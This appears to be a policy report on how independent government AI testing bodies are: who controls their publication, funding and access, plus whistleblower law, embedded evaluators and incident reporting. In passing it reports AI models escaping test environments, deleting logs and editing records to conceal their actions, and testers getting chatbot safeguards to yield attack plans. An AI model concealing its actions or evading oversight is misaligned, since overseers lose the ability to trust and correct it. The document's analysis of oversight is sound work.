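There is still good evidence that the warning was the institute's own view. It had published a chapter on loss of control in December 2025, when ministers preferred to talk about growth, and its report on oversight came out two months before Burnham took office in July. In August it disclosed an incident in its own testing that embarrassed both the institute and a developer. If the directors had been writing what the government asked for, they would have had little reason to include "highly uncertain" twice, since those words made the letter less useful to a Prime Minister calling for urgent action.

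The evidence about publication suggests the opposite. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and his office released it on the day he needed it. If Downing Street also requested the letter for the hearing, the institute had even less influence over the timing. Publication had some diplomatic drawbacks, because President Trump had told the United Nations in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. But Burnham had accepted those drawbacks when he announced his G20 plans, two months before the letter.

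Most likely, then, the institute reached its conclusion independently, and the public read it within a day because it agreed with the Prime Minister's policy. The contrast with December 2025 is consistent with this explanation. The evidence had become more worrying since then, with faster progress and several escapes from test environments, so the government was more alarmed partly because it was better informed. But ministers' aims had also changed, and both press releases favoured their aims at the time.

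A finding that obstructed Burnham's plans would be a much harder test of the institute's independence. The institute might find, for example, that expert inspectors working inside AI companies miss most hidden misbehaviour, which would undermine one of his four principles, or that a model already used across British public services conceals its mistakes. The institute is part of a department that answers to him, and no law obliges him to release a letter about such a finding the next day.

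## Legal protections for testers inside government

Andy Burnham could decide whether the public read the UK institute's warning. Statutory independence means that the law protects a public body's leadership, budget or right to publish, which takes some of those decisions away from politicians. No government AI testing body has much statutory independence, although several bodies in other fields do.

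### Five questions about independence

One can judge how independent a testing body is by asking who appoints and dismisses its head, who sets its budget, who approves its reports, who can force a company to cooperate, and what protects staff who object.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a useful comparison because its findings also embarrass companies and governments. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. Congress made it fully independent in a 1974 law, reasoning that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

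| | US testing centre | UK institute | EU AI Office | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | Commerce Department, with White House influence | Cabinet Office | European Commission | President; the Senate must approve appointments |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress and the Commerce Department | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Commission, within the EU budget | Congress, which sees the board's own request |
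| Who approves publication? | NIST and the Commerce Department, with White House influence | The institute, under ministers | Commission | The board's members, whom the law requires to publish |
| Who can compel access? | Nobody | Nobody | Commission, with fines | The board, by subpoena |
| What protects staff who object? | Federal whistleblower law | UK whistleblower law and the Civil Service Code | EU staff rules | Federal whistleblower law |

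The NTSB's clearest advantage is that it must publish a report on every accident it investigates. The law still lets it protect trade secrets, and it releases transcripts of cockpit recordings instead of the audio. When it sends a budget request to the White House, it must also send Congress a copy at the same time, so legislators can see what it asked for before anyone cuts it.

The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 brought it closer to the Prime Minister. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up the building of data centres. So one person had senior roles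 in testing AI, promoting it and advising the Prime Minister, who had the most use for the results. The institute also gets its money from ministers. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the Budget had added £500 million for cyber defences, testing frontier AI and protecting public services, but did not say how much would go to the institute.

The institute's lack of legal power over developers became a practical problem in September. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The request may explain why Anthropic refused to submit its latest model that month. It also means that a foreign government could interrupt British testing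 simply by making a request to developers.

The EU AI Office has the strongest access powers of the three AI bodies, but it is part of the Commission and has no separate legal right to publish. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds when it evaluates a model.

### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress let the President dismiss the heads of some American agencies only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without alleging any of these. He told her her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

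On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Federal Trade Commission exercises it by making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies. On the same day, the court upheld similar protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition".

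A body that only tests and publishes might still qualify for protection, because the justices left open whether an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" can have it. The NTSB comes fairly close to this, although it also hears appeals from pilots who lose their licences. On paper, its members have the same protection Slaughter had. Trump fired its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, on 5 May 2025 without explanation, according to Democracy Forward, which represents Brown. A federal judge relied on the *Slaughter* decision to dismiss both of Brown's lawsuits on 31 October 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

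According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court considers an agency to be using executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A law that let an American AI testing agency demand models from developers would probably give it such a mandate, and so weaken the constitutional case for protecting its director from removal.

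The White House did give reasons when it fired a second NTSB member, the Republican Todd Inman, in March 2026, including that he had missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the dismissal a "political hit job", according to Fortune (2026). Nobody has shown that either firing was a response to an accident report. But the board needs three members for a quorum, and *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that another departure would leave it with exactly three unless a new member arrived by 2 October. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way for Congress to restrain agencies that the President controls. Such a rule can also help a President who wants to stop an agency from working, because firing enough members prevents the rest from approving anything.

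Lower-ranking staff face a separate legal threat. The court didn't settle whether the President can directly remove officials whom department heads appoint, or what its reasoning means for the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thought the ruling could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. In a test case, all the judges of a federal appeals court will consider the dismissals of two immigration judges, which the administration justified by the President's constitutional powers (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* warned that the case could have significant implications for other federal workers. If the administration wins, a tester who objects to a change in a report may be much easier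 to fire.

Congress can still set general procedures for agencies, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned this power. A law requiring the centre to publish its results by a certain date would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one protecting its director from being fired. The President could fire a director who obeyed the law, but the next director would have the same duty.

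### The jobs figures and fixed release dates

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official American jobs figures on a fixed date, but this did not protect its commissioner when the figures were weak. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, accusing her of rigging the numbers without producing evidence that she had. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8, and the law gave her a four-year term but no protection from earlier removal.

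William Beach, whom Trump appointed to the same post in his first term, called McEntarfer's firing groundless. He said commissioners see the figures only after the staff have finished them, so she could hardly have rigged them.

After the firing, the bureau kept publishing unfavorable figures. In September it reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss. A few days later it estimated that there had been 911,000 fewer jobs in March than previously reported. Its staff followed established methods and a preannounced schedule, and investors would have noticed a missing report within minutes. The firing could still affect later commissioners, who now know they may be fired over an unwelcome number, and it may have made the public less willing to trust good figures.

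The US testing centre has no such calendar, so it missed no deadline when it left more than 30 completed evaluations unpublished. But even an agency with a calendar needs funding to keep to it. When Congress let government funding lapse in October 2025, the bureau couldn't carry out its household survey and never produced an unemployment rate for that month.

Britain has written more of this protection into law. A 2007 act created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. Its regulatory arm enforces a code of practice under which government statisticians announce release dates in advance and publish at 9.30 a.m. Each department's chief statistician decides the timing. Ministers can see some figures up to 24 hours early, but the Office for National Statistics stopped giving them early access to its figures in 2017.

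The authority can also publicly correct politicians. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, saying Johnson had misused official figures by claiming that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week after leaving the European Union. A similar regulator for AI tests could have objected to the claim of a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the government's 2025 press release on AI safeguards.

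Release dates for AI test results would need a different trigger, because developers keep their launch dates secret and testers can't predict when they will find something. A government could require a report 60 days after a tested model goes on public sale. If the developer hadn't yet fixed a dangerous flaw, the testers could publish a notice that they had withheld details and set a new date. A fixed deadline may push testers to publish before they understand a result, but they could say so in the report. Readers could at least tell when a report was overdue, which they can't do now.

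### What protects an American tester who objects

If a manager at the US centre removes the finding that a model deleted log entries to hide what it had done, a tester's first recourse could be the agency's scientific integrity policy, an internal rule against suppressing or distorting research. Most federal science agencies adopted such policies after 2009, partly because of the edits to climate reports under President Bush, and the Biden administration strengthened them.

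In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Agencies had to return to the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, while they wrote new ones. Under the order, research should be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must also allow dissenting views and, with exceptions, release the data and models behind influential findings. A tester could cite several of these requirements to argue for publishing results.

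The problem with the order is how it is enforced. The agency's head designates a senior appointee, who will often be a political one, to oversee alleged violations. That person can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. If testers wrote that a model had probably deleted entries to avoid detection, an appointee who disliked the sentence could call it insufficiently open about uncertainty. Philip Cooney edited climate reports without any scientific authority, but the appointee could cite the government's own standard for good science. The order may also improve weak research, and supporters point to real problems with studies that nobody can reproduce, but someone the administration chose would decide whether a given correction improves the science or suppresses a finding.

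Whistleblower law is stronger because Congress wrote it. The Whistleblower Protection Act bars agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress extended this protection to disclosures about censorship of research, defined as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information. The law therefore protects testers who report that findings were reframed or withheld, but only if they reasonably believe that the censorship breaks a law or would cause one of the other listed harms.

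The requirement to show a specific danger excludes many of the ways officials can influence a test. A tester who reveals that managers suppressed evidence that a model would soon help someone build a biological weapon has a good claim to protection. A specific danger is much harder to show when managers moved a caveat to the first paragraph, shortened a test from two weeks to two hours or never approved a test for hidden behaviour. The law doesn't normally protect complaints about policy decisions that managers were entitled to make.

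Legal protection also depends on whom the tester tells. An employee can disclose unclassified information to a journalist unless a law specifically prohibits it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' confidential business information without authorisation, and a developer could argue that a test report on its unreleased model contains a lot of it. A cautious tester would therefore take the complaint to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers.

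Testers have fewer protected ways to report classified findings. Telling a journalist or the public about them is unprotected and may be a crime. An employee of the Commerce Department can give classified information to the inspector general or the Special Counsel. The law also protects disclosures to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence services classified the information and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods.

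Staff at the National Security Agency, which has a leading role in the new classified benchmarking, work under separate rules. They can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A tester's warning could reach a few legislators this way within three weeks, but they couldn't normally repeat it in public.

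Even a successful complaint mainly protects the person who makes it. The tester may get back a job and lost pay, often years later, while the finding remains unpublished. The bodies that enforce the law are also vulnerable. In 2025 Trump fired the Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides employees' appeals, and the board went for months without enough members to issue decisions.

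### Whistleblowers and official secrets in Britain

British testers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects workers, including most civil servants, who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of one of these. Disclosures to an employer qualify for protection most easily. A worker who goes to the press must meet several further conditions, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

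The concealment clause could help a tester whose manager buried evidence that a model used in hospitals gave dangerous advice. It would help less if a minister delayed a report on deceptive behaviour in a laboratory test, where the danger is less immediate. Civil servants can also complain under the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to mislead ministers, Parliament or the public. An independent commission hears such complaints, but it can only recommend a remedy.

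The 1998 act does not protect anyone who commits a crime by making a disclosure, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 limits the protection it offers. Civil servants can face up to two years in prison for damaging disclosures about security and intelligence, defence or international relations, or for releasing information that helps people commit crimes. Much of the UK institute's work on misalignment probably falls outside those categories. But its joint tests with the American centre may involve confidential information from another government, which the law treats as potentially damaging even when the contents seem harmless.

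A tester on trial under the act couldn't argue that the public needed to know. The House of Lords confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive such disclosures. Parliament included neither proposal in the National Security Act 2023. The whistleblower law also excludes staff of the intelligence agencies, including those at the National Cyber Security Centre, which works with the institute on hacking by AI agents.

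### How the EU's scientific panel can raise an alarm

Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the AI Office. Neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers, publish their financial interests and take no instructions from anyone when doing the panel's work.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, or that a model belongs in the Act's strictest category but isn't in it. For example, the panel might learn from published research that the model that deletes its logs also does this in real companies. Its alert would give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. If the panel lacked information, it could ask the Commission to demand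 documents from the developer.

The Commission can then investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. It may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, and it can require the developer to provide access to the model through an online interface or to its source code. If the Commission confirms a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

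An alert puts the suspicion in writing and takes it outside the testing office's chain of command, so officials would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them. But the Commission may decide to do nothing, and the Act doesn't require it to publish the alert or explain its decision. The panel's experts must also keep confidential information secret. An expert who discovered that the Commission had shelved an alert to protect a European company would have no clear right under the Act to tell the public.

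Officials in the AI Office have their own protection under EU staff rules. They must report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If they get no adequate response in the time allowed, they can go to the European Parliament or the European Ombudsman, among others. They don't have the same protection if they go to a newspaper.

### Proposals to put the testers on a legal footing

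Establishing a testing body in law would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself free it to publish. Jay Obernolte's bill would give the American centre a legal basis, but how independent that makes the centre depends on whether the law also specifies who approves its reports and when they are due.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme or face penalties of $1 million a day. The programme would run classified tests and give each developer a formal report on its model. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight. The bill does not require the government to publish test results, so officials could learn about a model's risks without telling the public.

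Campaigners have also focused on making safety requirements mandatory. In September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) to demand binding safety standards and mandatory, independent evaluations. They wanted the evaluations to be "transparent", but didn't specify who would publish the results or how soon. Their minimum demands didn't include whistleblower protections, which they listed among other measures that deserved attention.

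A short publication clause based on the NTSB's could require the centre to report publicly on each model it evaluates within a fixed time of the model's release. The centre could leave out details that would help someone cause serious harm, but would have to say that it had done so and name the official who decided. Courts can order American agencies to carry out mandatory legal duties, so outsiders with a sufficient interest could sue over a missing report. At present they can only request documents and argue about exemptions.

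Britain has moved away from making its testing institute independent. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day. The government never passed it, and ministers moved the institute into the Cabinet Office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November 2026 that compelling access to models would still require legislation.

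Ministers have since spoken more favourably about new laws. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting child workers achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The first four inspectors could enter factories without the owners' consent and had to report to the government twice a year, but the institute has no such power or duty.

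The government's most concrete plan, announced by the Cabinet Office, is to look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Such reports would give the institute more evidence, but the same approval process would still determine whether the public saw any of it.

### What independence could cost

The institute's recent history is good evidence that a tester who works close to ministers can get their attention. Burnham raised its directors' concerns in Parliament a day after they wrote to him. When the White House interfered with the institute's access to models, the British government could take this up with Washington. The Cabinet Office later said that testing of the latest models had begun "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The institute waited 17 days, and an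 arm's-length agency might have waited longer.

Governments can ignore a testing body's findings even when it is free to publish them. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's locking system, but the Federal Aviation Administration let the manufacturer make improvements without a binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Later that year, the law that made the NTSB fully independent also required the transportation secretary to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. A similar duty would help an independent AI tester regain some of the attention it lost by leaving the minister's department.

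Intelligence agencies may share less with a body that ministers don't control. AI testers need secret information, such as how hostile states attack networks, and one careless report could expose a source. In Britain, however, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance, has a legal right to see their secrets. The Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from the commissioner's annual report, but must tell Parliament whether anything is missing. A similar rule for reports on AI would let ministers remove dangerous details but require them to disclose that they had done so.

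Developers might also cooperate less. They now tell British and American testers about weaknesses they would never put in writing for a regulator. If every conversation could end up in a public report, their lawyers would probably restrict what engineers say. The NTSB manages a similar problem by inviting manufacturers and airlines to contribute expertise to an investigation, while barring them from releasing information about it themselves or taking part in the final analysis. But aircraft makers can't easily keep a crash secret or withdraw from the investigation, whereas an AI developer under a voluntary agreement can keep a weakness secret and withdraw from testing.

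Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could rely less on early access to models. They think it could be an honest broker in international research, partly because Britain isn't one of the two AI superpowers. Foreign governments would be more likely to trust it in that role if they believed the Prime Minister couldn't block its findings.

The Supreme Court majority's more basic objection was that voters can hold a President responsible for an official the President can fire, but have little control over an independent expert. The justices added that officials who escape presidential control often become more subservient to Congress. An AI tester could come to depend on a few legislators who control its budget and have data centres in their districts. But voters can judge how a President handled a dangerous model only if they learn what the testers reported.

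## Evidence from outside the executive branch

Voters can also learn about AI risks from people the President doesn't control. Congress has its own auditors, some states have passed disclosure laws, a few developers let private evaluators into their offices, and foreign governments run tests. An administration can't simply order these people to keep quiet. But most of them need someone's permission to examine a frontier model, and whoever grants it may also be able to cut passages from their reports or end their access.

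### How Congress's auditors tested four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out investigations for Congress. The President appoints its head for a 15-year term, but only Congress can remove that person.

In spring 2026 GAO secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most widely used chatbots. With experts' help, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each (GAO, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Investigators then tried to obtain information that a real attacker could use.

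The investigators succeeded with all four products, in less than 12 hours each. Every product's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. After research, surveillance and interviews with experts, GAO judged the plans workable.

The tests show that the safeguards on all four products could fail against a persistent user. GAO tried only one scenario on each product and replaced the product names with letters, so the tests can't show how often this happens or which product is safest. GAO's summary of the design mentions no comparison group working without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Investigators also checked only the parts of the plans they could check safely.

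GAO did not need permission to run the tests because it used publicly available products. The four companies commented on the report, and GAO printed their comments in appendices, but GAO decided what to leave out. Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, requested the work, so a party that controls neither the White House nor Congress can still start such an investigation.

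The process is slow. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November, at least five months after the tests. Its rules let the member who requested a report hold it back for up to 30 days, which could explain most of the gap between those dates. Staff are also scarce. GAO told MeriTalk that it had accepted a request from Representative August Pfluger to study extremists' use of AI, but the work couldn't begin until staff had finished other projects.

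Congress can retaliate against GAO by cutting its budget. In 2025 a House committee proposed a cut of almost half, which Congress didn't adopt.

### Evaluators who work inside the developers

GAO's approach can't reveal what a developer knows about an unreleased model. To learn that, outsiders need access inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools.

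Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Independent evaluators can see that information and share their conclusions. The administration seems to have encouraged such arrangements, since Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

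Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

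METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they seldom do when a government edits a report. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have agreed with METR's.

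A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

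These are good reasons to discount a reassuring report from METR, but weaker reasons to discount the reports it has published. In November, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator trying to please its host would probably have left that out.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's presence at both companies should make them easier to compare, though a flaw in its methods could affect both sets of results.

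### Developers' incident reports and state laws

Developers also publish reports on their own failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had been misaligned in four incidents where they broke into real systems during tests. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those four cases, but the UK institute found one in its own incident, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have missed this concealment, the behaviour that matters most for human oversight.

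A developer chooses which incidents to report and how to describe them. The September letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting because voluntary reports had proved insufficient.

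California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

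The definition covers deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The model that switches off a monitoring tool in a simulated network might therefore never appear in a report to the state.

California's law also does more to inform officials than the public. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. In the documents they publish, developers can redact trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

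The federal government can't edit the reports that developers send to California, but it can try to overturn the law that requires them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override state laws, and the September letter asked senators not to trade strong ones for weaker federal standards. The administration has since moved towards its own reporting requirements. On 9 October its AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

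Companies that sell shares must also tell investors about important risks. In November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Companies have reason to be careful in such filings because investors can sue over misleading statements, but they also have a large financial reason to sound reassuring. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* put the possible value of Anthropic's listing at $2 trillion.

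### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them.

Governments take part through an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. Governments therefore have much less influence than they do over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries for policymakers need governments' line-by-line approval. If a nominee objects to a passage on loss of control, the writers can keep it after considering the objection.

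Britain and China backed the 2026 edition. The United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version, as Time magazine reported and Bengio confirmed. It isn't clear whether American officials objected to the contents or were simply withdrawing from another international project. Their refusal didn't stop publication or lead to any cuts, although American legislators may now take the report less seriously.

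The report relies mainly on published research, so it can't reveal a finding that a government or developer has kept to itself. If the US centre's unpublished evaluations contain evidence of a new danger, Bengio's writers probably don't have it either. The report also depends on the UK institute for its secretariat.

### Why Britain's testers lost access

A foreign institute can check American silence if it tests the same models and is free to publish. The UK institute did this in April 2026, when it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But the institute doesn't learn how developers train their leading models, so its view is incomplete.

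In September, Anthropic declined to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Financial Times. This was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers before a release (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The refusal might look like punishment because it came soon after the institute's August report on Mythos 5.

A White House request fits the evidence better than a quarrel between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold models back until American agencies had reviewed them.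 Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the story the next day. A quarrel with Anthropic wouldn't explain the request to OpenAI.

So the US government helped restrict British access. It was very likely responsible in the case of Mythos 5.1, but this is not certain, because Anthropic declined to comment and nobody has published the request. There is also some doubt because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Either American agencies had already finished reviewing Astra, or officials applied the policy less consistently than this official claimed.

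The stated reason was to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a sensible reason to briefly delay sharing an unusually strong hacking model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 shares an underlying model with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to everyone with stronger safeguards. British testers could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but they lacked Mythos 5.1, whose looser safeguards would show more of what the model could do.

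The security argument is weaker for the later models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If criminals can already use a model, keeping it from British testers does little to protect American systems, unless the testers would have received a version without the usual safeguards.

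No one has produced evidence that the White House wanted to stop the institute from publishing bad news. But the request had that effect for a time, because the US centre had stopped publishing on American models and the institute was the main government body that still did.

The administration reversed its request in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

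### The Pentagon's designation and the June export controls

The US government has twice taken serious action against Anthropic, a developer that publishes a lot about its models' dangers. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling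 still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The California ruling is the strongest evidence that officials punished a developer for speaking out. But Anthropic had spoken about limits on military use, and no court has found that the government punished it for publishing a test result.

A safety finding led to the export controls of 12 June. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

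The Commerce Department responded with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

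The government didn't publish the letter or explain it officially. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. Administration officials also believed the technique unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

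Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger too. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The company added that the US centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the worldwide shutdown is harder to justify. But the centre published no report on the safeguards, so the public knows its verdict only from the company whose safeguards it tested.

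Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute, and argued that Commerce could end that speculation by publicly explaining the threat. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called the system the government had created arbitrary. Political hostility may have made officials quicker to act, but Amazon's finding gave them a genuine reason to ask questions.

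### Whether the pressure discouraged disclosure

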